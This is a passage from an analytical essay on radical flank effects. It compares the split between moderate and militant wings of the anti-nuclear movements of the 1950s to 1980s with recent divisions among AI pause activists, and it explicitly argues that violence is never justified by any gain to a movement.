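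The letter persuaded many moderate groups to stay away. Instead, the coordinating committee and a local peace group held a legal demonstration on the last day, where 40,000 to 50,000 people formed a human chain between military sites. But the obstruction also helped the moderates. Leaders of two Christian peace organizations began to campaign on NATO's war plans, and one of them, Andreas Zumach, said that whatever people thought of the methods, the actions had ended a near-blackout in press coverage of the subject.

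## Whether militants made governments readier to deal with moderates

New Hampshire avoided another mass arrest at Seabrook in 1978 by offering a legal rally. The offer worked because the Clamshell Alliance's committee could call off the occupation. Many activists believe that governments make much larger bargains for similar reasons, and that ministers who have ignored petitioners for years will meet them once others sit in the road.

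### When officials would rather concede

A government facing disruption can tolerate it, suppress it or make concessions. Officials dislike rewarding people who break the law, because others may copy them, so they prefer to make any concessions to moderates. Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, argue that officials will do this only if a concession would harm them less than continued unrest and if the moderates can stop their supporters from drifting toward the militants. Militants increase the harm from doing nothing, but they can also make the moderates look unable to control the movement.

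Both outcomes appear in their examples, which come from violent crises. In Albania in late 1990, attackers lynched police officers and damaged public buildings. The communist leader Ramiz Alia then met the new Democratic Party, which had condemned the violence, and promised multiparty elections. In Sri Lanka in the 1970s, the moderate Tamil parties were too weak to keep their supporters. The Tamil Tigers, an armed group, displaced them, and the dispute became a civil war that the government won in 2009.

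*Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper, concludes that weak radical flanks help a movement more than strong ones, because a weak flank makes the center look moderate, while a strong one damages the movement's credibility and provokes a backlash.

### Gupta's model

In Devashree Gupta's bargaining model, from a 2002 paper on nationalist movements, moderates first decide whether to separate themselves clearly from the radicals. Officials then decide whether to concede. If they refuse, the outcome depends on whether they are strong enough to repress the movement.

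Moderates who have distanced themselves from the radicals get the whole benefit of any concession, and the radicals lose ground, while moderates who have not done so share the concession with the radicals. A strong government that refuses to concede represses both groups in either case. If a weak government refuses, the radicals gain at the moderates' expense when the moderates have distanced themselves, and the two groups share the victory when they have not.

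Gupta also asks what happens to the radicals, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Moderates gain | Moderates lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Radicals gain** | The whole movement grows stronger | The movement radicalizes and moderates leave (negative flank effect) |
| **Radicals lose** | Officials make mild concessions and the movement becomes more moderate (positive flank effect) | The whole movement weakens |

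Her use of "positive" is narrower than Haines's, because it leaves out gains that the radicals share.

Rooney (2024), in *Harmony in Discord*, a thesis on the civil rights movement, sets out the model's conditions. The movement must contain rival groups, and officials must see the difference between them. The moderates must be able and willing to signal that difference, although they may lose supporters who care about the whole movement. Officials must also feel vulnerable, and they must be able to bear the loss of voters or allies who dislike the concession, as well as any spending or change of policy it requires.

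### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government faces a campaign against one of its weapons programs. The numbers below are invented and measure political damage to the government in arbitrary units. Giving the moderates the policy they want does 6 units of damage. Repressing the whole movement, including its lawful groups, does 8 and ends all disruption. Disruption does 2 if the movement only marches and lobbies, and 10 once militants start blockading bases. A concession removes only the disruption that the moderates can calm, so its total damage is 6 plus the damage from whatever disruption remains.

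| Situation | Do nothing | Concede to moderates | Repress everyone | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No militants; moderates can calm 90% | 2 | 6.2 | 8 | Do nothing |
| Blockades; officials think moderates can calm 90% | 10 | 7 | 8 | Concede |
| Blockades; officials think moderates can calm 30% | 10 | 13 | 8 | Repress |

The militants help at first, because a government that had ignored the moderates now concedes to them. In the last row, the blockades are no worse, but officials no longer believe that a deal with the moderates would end them. The moderates are then worse off than if the militants had never appeared, because they have lost their freedom to campaign. With these numbers, officials concede only if they think the moderates can end more than 80 percent of the disruption.

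Democratic governments can usually choose instead to punish only the militants. If jailing a few organizers added 3 to the government's burden and brought the burden from disruption back down to 2, the total would be 5, and officials would have no reason to concede anything. The British government did roughly this to the Committee of 100 in 1961 and 1962.

### SANE and the pacifists

American campaigners against nuclear testing were better placed than the British to make the bargain work, because their moderates and militants started out on good terms. In April 1957 Norman Cousins, the editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, and other opponents of nuclear weapons met in Philadelphia. The group they formed there developed into SANE (Scott, 2024, *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)*). Historians of the movement generally describe the result of these discussions as a deliberate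 division of labor, in which SANE would appeal to the general public and pacifists willing to go to jail would act through their own committee.

The pacifists' committee, Non-Violent Action Against Nuclear Weapons (later the Committee for Non-Violent Action), acted before SANE went public. In August 1957, on the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, it held a protest at the Nevada test site that led to 11 arrests, as Friends Journal (1958), a Quaker magazine, reported. SANE made its debut that November with a newspaper advertisement by Cousins, signed by 48 prominent Americans, that called on all countries to stop nuclear testing immediately.

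Unlike Russell in Britain, the American pacifists had not broken away from the moderate organization, so SANE's leaders had no desertion to resent.

### The voyage of the Golden Rule

Albert Bigelow, a retired naval commander who had become a Quaker after the war, was one of the people arrested in Nevada. He had tried to bring the White House a petition against testing, but officials turned him away. In January 1958 he and three others wrote to President Eisenhower that they would sail a 30-foot boat, the Golden Rule, into the testing zone around Eniwetok in the Marshall Islands.

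*The Long Voyage* (Wittner, 2010) uses officials' private messages to show that the protesters' plan to sail into the nuclear test zone alarmed them. The American commander in the Pacific warned that the crew, whom he called "Communists or misguided humanitarians", wanted either to stop the tests or, if a test killed somebody, to turn more people against testing. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried that closing off a large area of ocean would anger other countries, but also that leniency would encourage Japanese protesters to sail. These messages are good evidence for one part of the bargaining argument, that militants can make it harder for governments to carry on as before.

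But the government offered SANE nothing in response. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the testing program, banned Americans from entering the zone, and officials pressed Japan to keep its citizens out. When the boat reached Honolulu, a federal court ordered the crew to stay there. They sailed anyway, and the authorities arrested them at sea and put them on probation. When they sailed again, they went to prison for sixty days.

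By then they had met the Reynolds family, who were sailing around the world in their boat, the Phoenix. Earle Reynolds was an anthropologist who had studied the effects of the atomic bomb in Hiroshima for an American government commission. The family decided to finish the voyage, and on July 1, 1958, Earle announced by radio that the Phoenix was entering the zone. The Coast Guard arrested him the next day. A court sentenced him to two years in prison, but a higher court later ruled in his favor.

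The arrests brought publicity that a petition could not have, though the boats themselves did not stop the tests. People picketed federal buildings in Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and other cities with signs reading "Stop the tests, not the Golden Rule". In San Francisco, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, more than 400 people asked the district attorney to arrest them too, in support of the crew. While free on bail, Reynolds gave 58 major talks and appeared on 21 radio and eight television programs.

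SANE supported the voyage. It telegraphed political leaders that it joined the crew in protesting the tests and that the Atomic Energy Commission was claiming powers it did not have. By challenging the ban itself, a law-abiding organization could defend people who had defied a court without defending law-breaking in general. Cousins went further, helping to pay for the voyage and praising both boats in his magazine. Collins, by contrast, disowned the North Pickenham protest later that year.

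In late August 1958 Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing from October 31 and join talks on a treaty. Wittner presents this as a retreat in the face of public opposition. Dulles's advice supports that interpretation, since he told Eisenhower that the political losses from further tests would outweigh "the slight military gains" (OpEdNews, 2023). But the opposition was worldwide and had begun before the voyage. An American test in 1954 had irradiated a Japanese fishing boat and led to a mass movement in Japan. In March 1958 the Soviet Union had also announced a halt to its own tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. The two boats may have added to the political losses Dulles had in mind, but he had plenty of reason to give the same advice without them.

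If the voyage did contribute to the suspension, this was not a positive flank effect in Gupta's narrow sense, because SANE had not kept its distance from the pacifists and both wings got part of what they wanted. The pacifists did not lose influence afterwards either. Their boat inspired the activists who founded Greenpeace, which sent its first boat toward an American nuclear test in Alaska in 1971. By late 1987 Greenpeace had three million members in 17 countries, although it still relied on small, spectacular actions.

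### The accusation that hurt SANE

SANE suffered more from alleged links with communists than from its support for people who had defied a court. In May 1960, its New York branch was preparing a rally at Madison Square Garden. Senator Thomas Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, alleged that communists were responsible for planning it, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the allegations six days before the rally. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement* (1960) records the hearing.

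The rally went ahead and drew 20,000 people, according to the University of Pennsylvania Libraries' *SANE, Inc. Greater Philadelphia Council (Pa.) Records*. The Harvard Crimson quoted SANE's political action director, Sanford Gottlieb, as saying that the national committee had ended the charters of the New York groups that November and set up new ones. Cousins said that SANE barred communists and anyone else who was not free to judge other countries by the standards they applied to the United States. H. Stuart Hughes, a Harvard historian who sponsored SANE, responded to the senators by accusing them of trying to discredit the whole peace movement.

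According to a reference article from EBSCO, Cousins's "confused response" to Dodd compromised SANE's early success. It is not clear how many members SANE lost, but it gave up a lot for respectability by closing its groups in New York, where it had just filled Madison Square Garden.

Senators could have attacked SANE for supporting the Golden Rule, since its co-chairman had helped to pay for the boat, which defied a federal court. Accusing SANE of communism was probably more useful to them because it cast doubt on the group's loyalty, whereas the boat's crew was led by a former naval officer who had openly accepted prison. Communism also divided the Japanese movement. The Communist Party had become increasingly dominant in its main organization, Gensuikyo. Gensuikyo had promised to denounce the first government to resume testing, but it never issued the statement after the Soviet Union resumed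 in 1961. Opponents of all testing began moving to rival groups.

### What Cousins owed to the militants

Of the moderates in these campaigns, Cousins gained the most impressive access, through his role in the 1963 treaty. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, traces that role to Pope John XXIII, who asked Cousins to talk to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about relations with the Vatican. Before leaving, Cousins met President Kennedy in November 1962 and offered to carry a message. Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that the US administration wanted peaceful relations and that a test ban would be an important step toward them.

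Cousins spent more than three hours alone with Khrushchev that December. Five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about a test ban. The talks soon ran into trouble over inspections. Khrushchev believed the Americans would accept between two and four a year and had persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three. Kennedy demanded more. Kennedy saw Cousins for 80 minutes in March 1963 and sent him back. After a six-hour conversation with Cousins in April, Khrushchev accepted the dispute was an honest misunderstanding and said Kennedy should make the next move.

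Cousins urged Kennedy to give a speech offering the Soviet people a new approach. He also wrote a draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter used to prepare the address at American University that June. There Kennedy announced high-level talks in Moscow and a halt to American tests in the atmosphere. The negotiators agreed on a treaty six weeks later. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, calls Cousins's role important and overlooked but grants that it was small.

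There is little sign that the militants helped moderates gain any of this access. Cousins already had access to senior politicians in 1956, before the pacifists formed their committee, when he helped persuade the Democratic presidential candidate, Adlai Stevenson, to campaign for an end to testing. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins, 1986* (1986), Cousins recalled that Eisenhower had asked him to visit the Soviet Union in 1959 to encourage contacts between well-informed citizens of the two countries. If his memory was right, the request is also evidence against guilt by association, because it came a year after he helped finance a voyage that Eisenhower's officials tried to stop.

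Kennedy's reasons for dealing with Cousins also do not fit the bargaining argument, which predicts that he would want Cousins to calm American protesters. He needed someone Khrushchev would trust, and later someone to organize support for the treaty in the Senate. Cousins directed a citizens' committee for that purpose, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. In Wittner's account, Cousins had more influence because SANE made him the respected leader of a movement. Wittner does not mention the pacifists or their boats when he explains the treaty, though he wrote admiringly about them elsewhere.

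The pacifists might still have helped indirectly by keeping testing in the news. In 1962 they sent out three more boats, named Everyman I, II and III. The authorities stopped the first boat 15 miles from San Francisco, but the second spent days in the Pacific test zone. The third reached Leningrad in October. When Soviet officials refused to let the crew hand out leaflets, some crew members began to sink the boat and others jumped into the near-freezing water to swim ashore. The protest showed that the pacifists opposed both sides' weapons, but it can hardly have been why Khrushchev received Cousins two months later. The Cuban missile crisis, also in October, gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a much stronger reason to talk.

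The treaty looks like a positive flank effect in Gupta's table because moderates got a limited concession that eased public fear of fallout, while testing continued underground and the pacifists were no closer to disarmament. But the table classifies outcomes without explaining them, and a government could have produced the same result for diplomatic reasons, without any influence from the Golden Rule protest.

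### Statistics on whole campaigns

Political scientists have compared large numbers of campaigns to find out how often militants help. Most of these studies, including Chenoweth and Schock's, use the NAVCO dataset, which covers attempts to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. The table gives the raw comparisons from two of these studies.

| Comparison | With a violent flank | Without one |
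|---|---|---|
| Chenoweth and Schock: campaigns that succeeded, any armed flank | 22 of 48 (46%) | 35 of 58 (60%) |
| Chenoweth and Schock: only flanks from inside the movement | 12 of 29 (41%) | 35 of 58 (60%) |
| Chenoweth and Schock: only separate armed groups | 10 of 19 (53%) | 35 of 58 (60%) |
| Belgioioso and colleagues: years with substantial gains | 43 of 93 (46%) | 77 of 211 (36%) |

The overall gap that Chenoweth and Schock found would arise by chance about one time in seven, and it remained uncertain after they accounted for factors such as democracy and population. The gap for flanks from inside the movement was larger and less likely to be due to chance, perhaps because outsiders blame a movement more for its own gunmen than for another group's. Chenoweth and Schock also estimated that campaigns with armed flanks drew about 50,000 people at their peak, compared with about 100,000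 for those without. They warn that causation could run the other way, because disappointing turnout may lead some activists to take up arms.

They compared four campaigns to look more closely at causes, and concluded that armed flanks seriously damaged the campaigns in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa between 1952 and 1961. In the two successful campaigns, in the Philippines in the mid-1980s and in South Africa after 1983, armed flanks both helped and hurt. If effects differ this much from case to case, flanks can matter even when their average effect is close to zero.

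Belgioioso and colleagues studied 109 campaigns between 1946 and 2006, treating each year of a campaign as a separate observation. They counted a campaign as having a violent fringe in any year when groups that shared its goals carried out at least three terrorist attacks. After accounting for how campaigns were organized, they found that terrorism was associated with more concessions mainly where the nonviolent campaign had a clear central leadership. They found no such pattern for riots. Both results fit the bargaining argument, because organized attacks are a more credible threat of further violence than riots are, and a central leadership is better able to ensure calm.

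The two studies appear to disagree partly because they measure different things. Chenoweth and Schock counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved everything it wanted within a year of its peak. Belgioioso and colleagues also counted partial gains, such as a change of policy or the start of negotiations, which are closer to what the bargaining argument is about. A government might concede something to the moderates after an attack without ever granting everything the campaign wanted. But Belgioioso and colleagues' finding is fragile, because the effect disappeared when they replaced terrorism with NAVCO's broader measure of violent radical flanks. Many of their observations are also successive years of the same campaign, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate campaigns would.

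Tompkins (2015) used a later version of the NAVCO data in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* and found that governments used more repression against campaigns with radical flanks. Fewer people took part after the repression, but the campaigns did not necessarily make less progress. Chenoweth (2023) reviewed the research in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* and concluded that organized armed violence seems to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed violence, such as rioting, are less clear.

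### Why these campaigns are a poor match for sit-downs

None of these studies would have counted the crew of the Golden Rule as a violent flank. NAVCO treats sit-ins and civil disobedience as nonviolent methods, so the Committee of 100 and the Greenham women would count as nonviolent.

The protesters' goals were also different. A ruler who gives in to a campaign for his removal loses power, and perhaps his freedom or his life, whereas Eisenhower and Kennedy could stop nuclear testing and remain president. A democratic government risks less by making concessions of this kind, so it may make them without the threat of something worse. But it also risks less by putting up with disruption, because a few hundred people sitting in a road do not threaten to overthrow anyone.

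Few of the campaigns took place in democracies. The average country in Chenoweth and Schock's data scored about -3 on a scale from -10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Belgioioso and colleagues add that the democratic cases are unusual, because people who can vote a government out rarely try to overthrow it. Many of the exceptions are separatist movements, to which governments are especially reluctant to concede. Autocrats can also repress lawful groups more freely than elected politicians can. Elected politicians have to consider how voters will react to a concession, so militants' effects on public opinion, which survey experiments have measured, matter more to them.

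Even the finding about central leadership is hard to apply to anti-nuclear campaigns. SANE's national committee was strong enough to close its New York groups, which the Clamshell Alliance could never have done because it made decisions by consensus. But SANE could not have ordered the pacifists' boats back to port, so it could not offer an end to the protests in exchange for a treaty.

Studies of ordinary politics in the United States come closer to the anti-nuclear cases. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015), in *Are You One of Those Women?*, found that open conflict between women's groups in Texas helped the groups win an equal rights amendment. SANE, however, kept its access without quarreling with the pacifists. But Cousins had contacts that few campaigners could match.

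Grandy and Hiatt (2024), in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, examined opposition to hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. The radical flank effect was stronger and the companies did worse where regulators had a lot of discretion, but the effect reversed and the companies did better where regulators had little. A likely reason is that officials need discretion to offer moderates a compromise. If the same holds for weapons policy, militants had their best chance of helping SANE with decisions that a president could make alone, such as the 1958 suspension of nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where some members had already tried to tie SANE to communism.

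## What the record says about splits among AI pause activists

Activists who want to halt the development of more powerful AI have split over some of the same questions as opponents of nuclear weapons, though there are far fewer of them. Most fear that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will build systems that surpass human abilities and that nobody can control. They usually demand that developers pause the training of more capable general-purpose systems, preferably under a treaty that binds every country.

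AI pause activists disagree about whether to break the law, whether to condemn AI developers personally, and how to deal with violence by individuals. A group can be radical on one of these issues and moderate on another. PauseAI US, for instance, insists on obeying the law but is much harsher toward AI developers than most of its allies are.

### The groups

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause. That May, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI organizes legal marches and encourages people to write to their legislators. PauseAI US is a separate organization with a similar program, led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist.

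Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024 to practice civil disobedience. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in November 2025, calls it the most radical of the groups. ControlAI, at the moderate end, lobbies politicians and buys advertising but holds no demonstrations.

### Whether to break the law

PauseAI told Transformer that Kirchner and Reichstadter started Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

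Stop AI was also hostile to people who shared many of its fears. The same month, one of its protesters jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. The effective altruism movement has paid for much of the research on AI safety, and the speaker chaired a trust that helps govern Anthropic. In April another protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology.

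The essay *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues that repeated warnings from researchers and campaigners are ignored because powerful interests profit from the technology. Campaigners then turn to sit-ins and blockades. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, the political scientist Markus Holdo (2026) argues more generally that disruptive protest forces people to face injustices they would rather ignore. Bertrand Russell defended the Committee of 100 in similar terms. Both arguments give reasons to expect attention, but neither offers evidence that the attention helps lawful groups.

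In a mid-2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI leaders Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians who privately accept the danger do nothing because no voters press them to act. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore wants to look like a large group of ordinary citizens. The appeal lists several ways the movement could fail, including violent or illegal factions attaching themselves to it and destroying its legitimacy.

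Yet Da Rui and Fournes still see a role for radicals in the movement. They borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who held that a successful movement needs four kinds of people: citizens, organizers, reformers inside institutions, and rebels. They describe PauseAI as an organizer and say that radical activists widen the range of ideas the public will consider, but they refuse to ally with anyone whose tactics might undermine PauseAI's aims.

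Cathy Rogers, a researcher who works with Social Change Lab, is more positive about a mix of groups. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, she recommends the "strategic and tactical diversity" of the climate movement, where some groups try to change how the public thinks and others press for specific measures. Such diversity need not include lawbreaking.

The closest nuclear parallel is the break between CND and the Committee of 100, because in both cases people left a lawful organization to commit civil disobedience for much the same cause. CND lost its president, while the two activists who left PauseAI did not lead it. PauseAI also has not had to fight over civil disobedience at conference after conference, as CND did, because the people who wanted it have left.

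### Hunger strikes, a trial and arrests

Some of the best-publicized protests against AI have broken no law. In September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. After two weeks, The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) counted three men on hunger strike in the two cities. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, sat outside Google DeepMind and used this drastic tactic to make a fairly mild request. In his statement, published in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing its most advanced models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same.

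Reichstadter took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), *Business Insider*, *Futurism* and *The Verge* covered the protest, but neither company responded. Sympathizers disagreed about whether it was worthwhile. One reader of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argued that it would mostly reach people who already agreed, and might encourage others to harm themselves for the same attention. Another thought effective altruists were much too quick to dismiss such tactics. The coverage partly supports the first reader's argument, because people who read about technology and business were probably more likely than most to know the arguments already.

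The courts have begun to punish blockades more severely. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, went to jail for helping to chain and lock OpenAI's doors and refusing to leave. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) gives her term as seven days, while the Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) gives it as 14. Reports called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI, but police had booked Reichstadter into the county jail the previous December for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn seems to have been the first such protester sentenced to jail by a court.

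The jury did not accept that Kaufmyn's fear of AI justified breaking the law. In 1981, the Plowshares Eight had failed with a similar argument about nuclear weapons. San Francisco's district attorney called the verdict "a resounding message" against protesters who endanger public safety. The physicist Max Tegmark thought it farcical that she was in jail while AI executives, who say their products might cause human extinction, were not. News of the trial could have pushed different people in opposite directions, as these two reactions show.

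On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, more than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters. Many wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. According to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), the speakers and marchers included David Krueger, an AI professor, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Police arrested about four people. Pho (2026) identifies one of them as Reichstadter in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, published by the news site *Mission Local*. A police lieutenant said each would get a ticket and a court date and then be released.

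Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from a hunger strike at the same building. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender wanted Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop developing AI altogether, and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. These demands were extreme, but Callender had listed eight conditions and would end the strike if the company met any one of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). The strike reached its tenth day on December 2.

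The table shows how small these protests have been.

| Date | Protest | Taking part | Police action |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Blockade of OpenAI's offices, San Francisco | Not reported | 3 arrests |
| February 2026 | Legal march past AI companies' offices, London | About 300 | None reported |
| August 10, 2026 | Two-hour occupation of OpenAI's office, Washington | 13 students | All 13 removed |
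| November 19, 2026 | Rally and blockade at Anthropic, San Francisco | More than 100 | About 4 arrests |

The figures for the Washington occupation come from *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). Da Rui and Fournes describe the London march, which PauseAI helped organize, as the largest AI safety protest up to that time. The Committee of 100's largest demonstration drew 12,000 people. Stop AI is much closer in size to a Plowshares group than to the Committee.

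Activists may be few partly because people who fear for humanity's survival are often unwilling to take personal risks over it. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the problem and how open they are to drastic measures. The Committee of 100 faced the same reluctance when most of those arrested paid their fines and went home.

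### Companies as targets

The nuclear campaigns mainly tried to change government policy, while Stop AI and the hunger strikers have mostly targeted companies. This weakens the comparison with the Committee of 100. Officials who face disruption can offer moderates a law, a treaty or a vote. OpenAI cannot sign a treaty, and a company that stopped work alone would expect its rivals to continue, which is presumably why Trazzi asked DeepMind for only a conditional promise.

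A company also has little reason to negotiate with PauseAI to end blockades, because PauseAI has no influence over Stop AI. And the blockades are easy to endure, because a few people in front of a door do not stop engineers from training a model. The mass occupation at Wyhl, by contrast, stopped construction of a nuclear plant.

Callender relied on embarrassment instead. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Callender reasoned that a strike of more than forty days would be "bad press for Anthropic" and threatened to go to OpenAI next. Embarrassment might work better on a company that sells to the public than on a defense ministry. But Callender also wanted a warning that AI might kill everyone, and it is hard to embarrass Anthropic with that danger because the company had already told investors in its own sales documents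 that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

In one respect the AI activists are in a better position than CND was. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay suggesting that the industry improve AI more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported it, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *Politicians to Humanity*, but political leaders were not ready to act. British defense ministers never suggested slowing their own weapons program for safety. Moderate campaigners can now quote the executives to legislators without needing a radical flank.

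### Whether to condemn people or only what they do

In 2026 PauseAI announced that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. Both groups rejected law-breaking, so the dispute was about how to talk to opponents. PauseAI accepted criticism of AI developers' actions but condemned attacks on their character, which it considered contrary to its commitment to nonviolence.

Elmore believes it is wrong to work for AI companies or to defend them, and she tells individuals so on social media. She argues that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that public condemnation brings in donations and recruits. In a blog post she compared the position of AI developers with that of the defendants at Nuremberg, who argued that no law had forbidden what they did. Plowshares activists also appealed to Nuremberg, but to defend their own actions. She has said that her posts represent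 the outlook of PauseAI US.

Some of Elmore's supporters cite the radical flank effect. One, who admitted not having looked into the research, wrote that her approach was a special case of the effect and that social movement scholars roughly agree it works. This overstates the agreement. Experiments have found anything from no gain to a moderate gain for the less radical group, and they tested tactics and demands, not personal insults. Another reader suggested that a conciliatory group and a confrontational one could work as a "good cop, bad cop" team, though this would require people to tell the two apart.

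The two groups' names make this difficult. One reader who replied to da Rui and Fournes predicted that unless one group changed its name, anything either did would affect the reputation of both, even if they said they were separate. A national newspaper's confusion of CND with the Direct Action Committee in 1958 supports this prediction, since their names were nothing alike. The pause groups' shared past may be another obstacle, as Dasch and colleagues suspected it was for the invented groups in their American experiment.

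The replies also give some evidence about donations, though only from a few people. One man who works on AI policy said that Elmore had compared him to a supporter of slavery because he went to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. He said he would not donate to PauseAI US while she was there, or to PauseAI while it kept the same name. Another reader looked through Elmore's posts, thought someone like her was probably good for the cause, and considered donating. Alvaro Cuba, who raises money for PauseAI US, replied that people who join AI companies mostly hear praise online and ought to hear some criticism.

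If other donors react in these two ways, harsh language may increase donations to PauseAI US and reduce donations to PauseAI. That would be a negative flank effect on PauseAI's funding, the reverse of what Haines found for the civil rights moderates. PauseAI had little money to lose. It had spent under $600,000 since 2023, and in mid-2026 it expected to run out of money in October. Some readers suspected that PauseAI broke with PauseAI US mainly to reassure funders. Others disliked Elmore's manner but thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as violence.

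Harsh criticism could also alienate campaigners' allies inside the companies. Safety researchers there might supply evidence for PauseAI to show legislators, but they have less reason to help people who talk of putting them on trial. But Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused AI leaders of gambling with people's lives, which is close to what Elmore says. It is unknown whether criticism like Elmore's influenced Coxon's decision.

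The nearest nuclear case is SANE's decision to close its New York groups in 1960, when a national organization also tried to protect its reputation by cutting off part of its own movement. SANE could end the groups' charters. PauseAI can withdraw its name from its own chapters, but PauseAI US is legally separate and has kept the name. Another difference is that a hostile senator accused SANE's organizers of being communists, while the complaints about Elmore came largely from people who also fear AI.

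### Threats and an attempted firebombing

Both PauseAI and Stop AI reject violence, but each has had to respond to the conduct of someone connected with it. In November 2025 Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It said it feared for OpenAI's employees and had warned the authorities and AI companies. Goldman identifies the man as Kirchner. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told staff to shelter in place. He disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026.

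On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When Stop AI told him it would, he stopped posting there. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

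Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups and warned that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said nonviolent protest gave people "something other than violence to do".

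One suspect's chat messages cannot settle this argument, because they show that he was interested in both groups but not whether the groups made him more or less dangerous, or had no effect. The episode does show how easily guilt by association can spread. Elmore was on her way to a demonstration in Washington when reporters began asking her about a man who had posted on another organization's server. She told Goldman that PauseAI US was "being really smeared", though she expected people to learn to distinguish the groups as they heard more about AI.

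The November case looks like an extreme version of the quarrel at Seabrook, where some members of the Clamshell Alliance, a group committed to civil disobedience, wanted to escalate. But even that faction continued to describe itself as nonviolent. The April attack is closer to the 1983 riot at Krefeld, because the peace movement's leaders could neither control nor expel the people who threw stones. However, the Krefeld rioters attacked police and a motorcade in public, and nobody in the main nuclear campaigns did anything as personal as trying to burn down an opponent's home. The nuclear cases are therefore a poor guide to how the public would respond to such an attack.

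### Why a contrast effect does not justify violence

Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics, including property damage and stone-throwing, slightly increased support for a separate lawful group. This is a weak reason for activists to welcome or commit violence, because the groups in the experiments were invented and no participant read about an attempt to burn down a home. Participants also had no reason to fear for their own safety, and no police force cracked down on the lawful group in response.

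The cause itself did not gain even in the experiments, and the large French study found that extreme actions harmed the whole climate movement. Campaigns against governments and occupiers have also tended to attract fewer people when they had armed flanks.

Moderates who relied on a violent flank would undermine the effect they wanted. In the Austrian experiment, moderates gained only when they distanced themselves from the radicals. If PauseAI privately welcomed attacks while condemning them in public, it would be helping to put people in danger and would lose any advantage as soon as someone found out.

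The most important objection is that no rise in an organization's popularity justifies trying to kill or maim someone, and this holds regardless of these results. Pause activists have a particular reason to accept it, because their main complaint is that AI companies are risking people's lives without their consent.

### Members, meetings and polls

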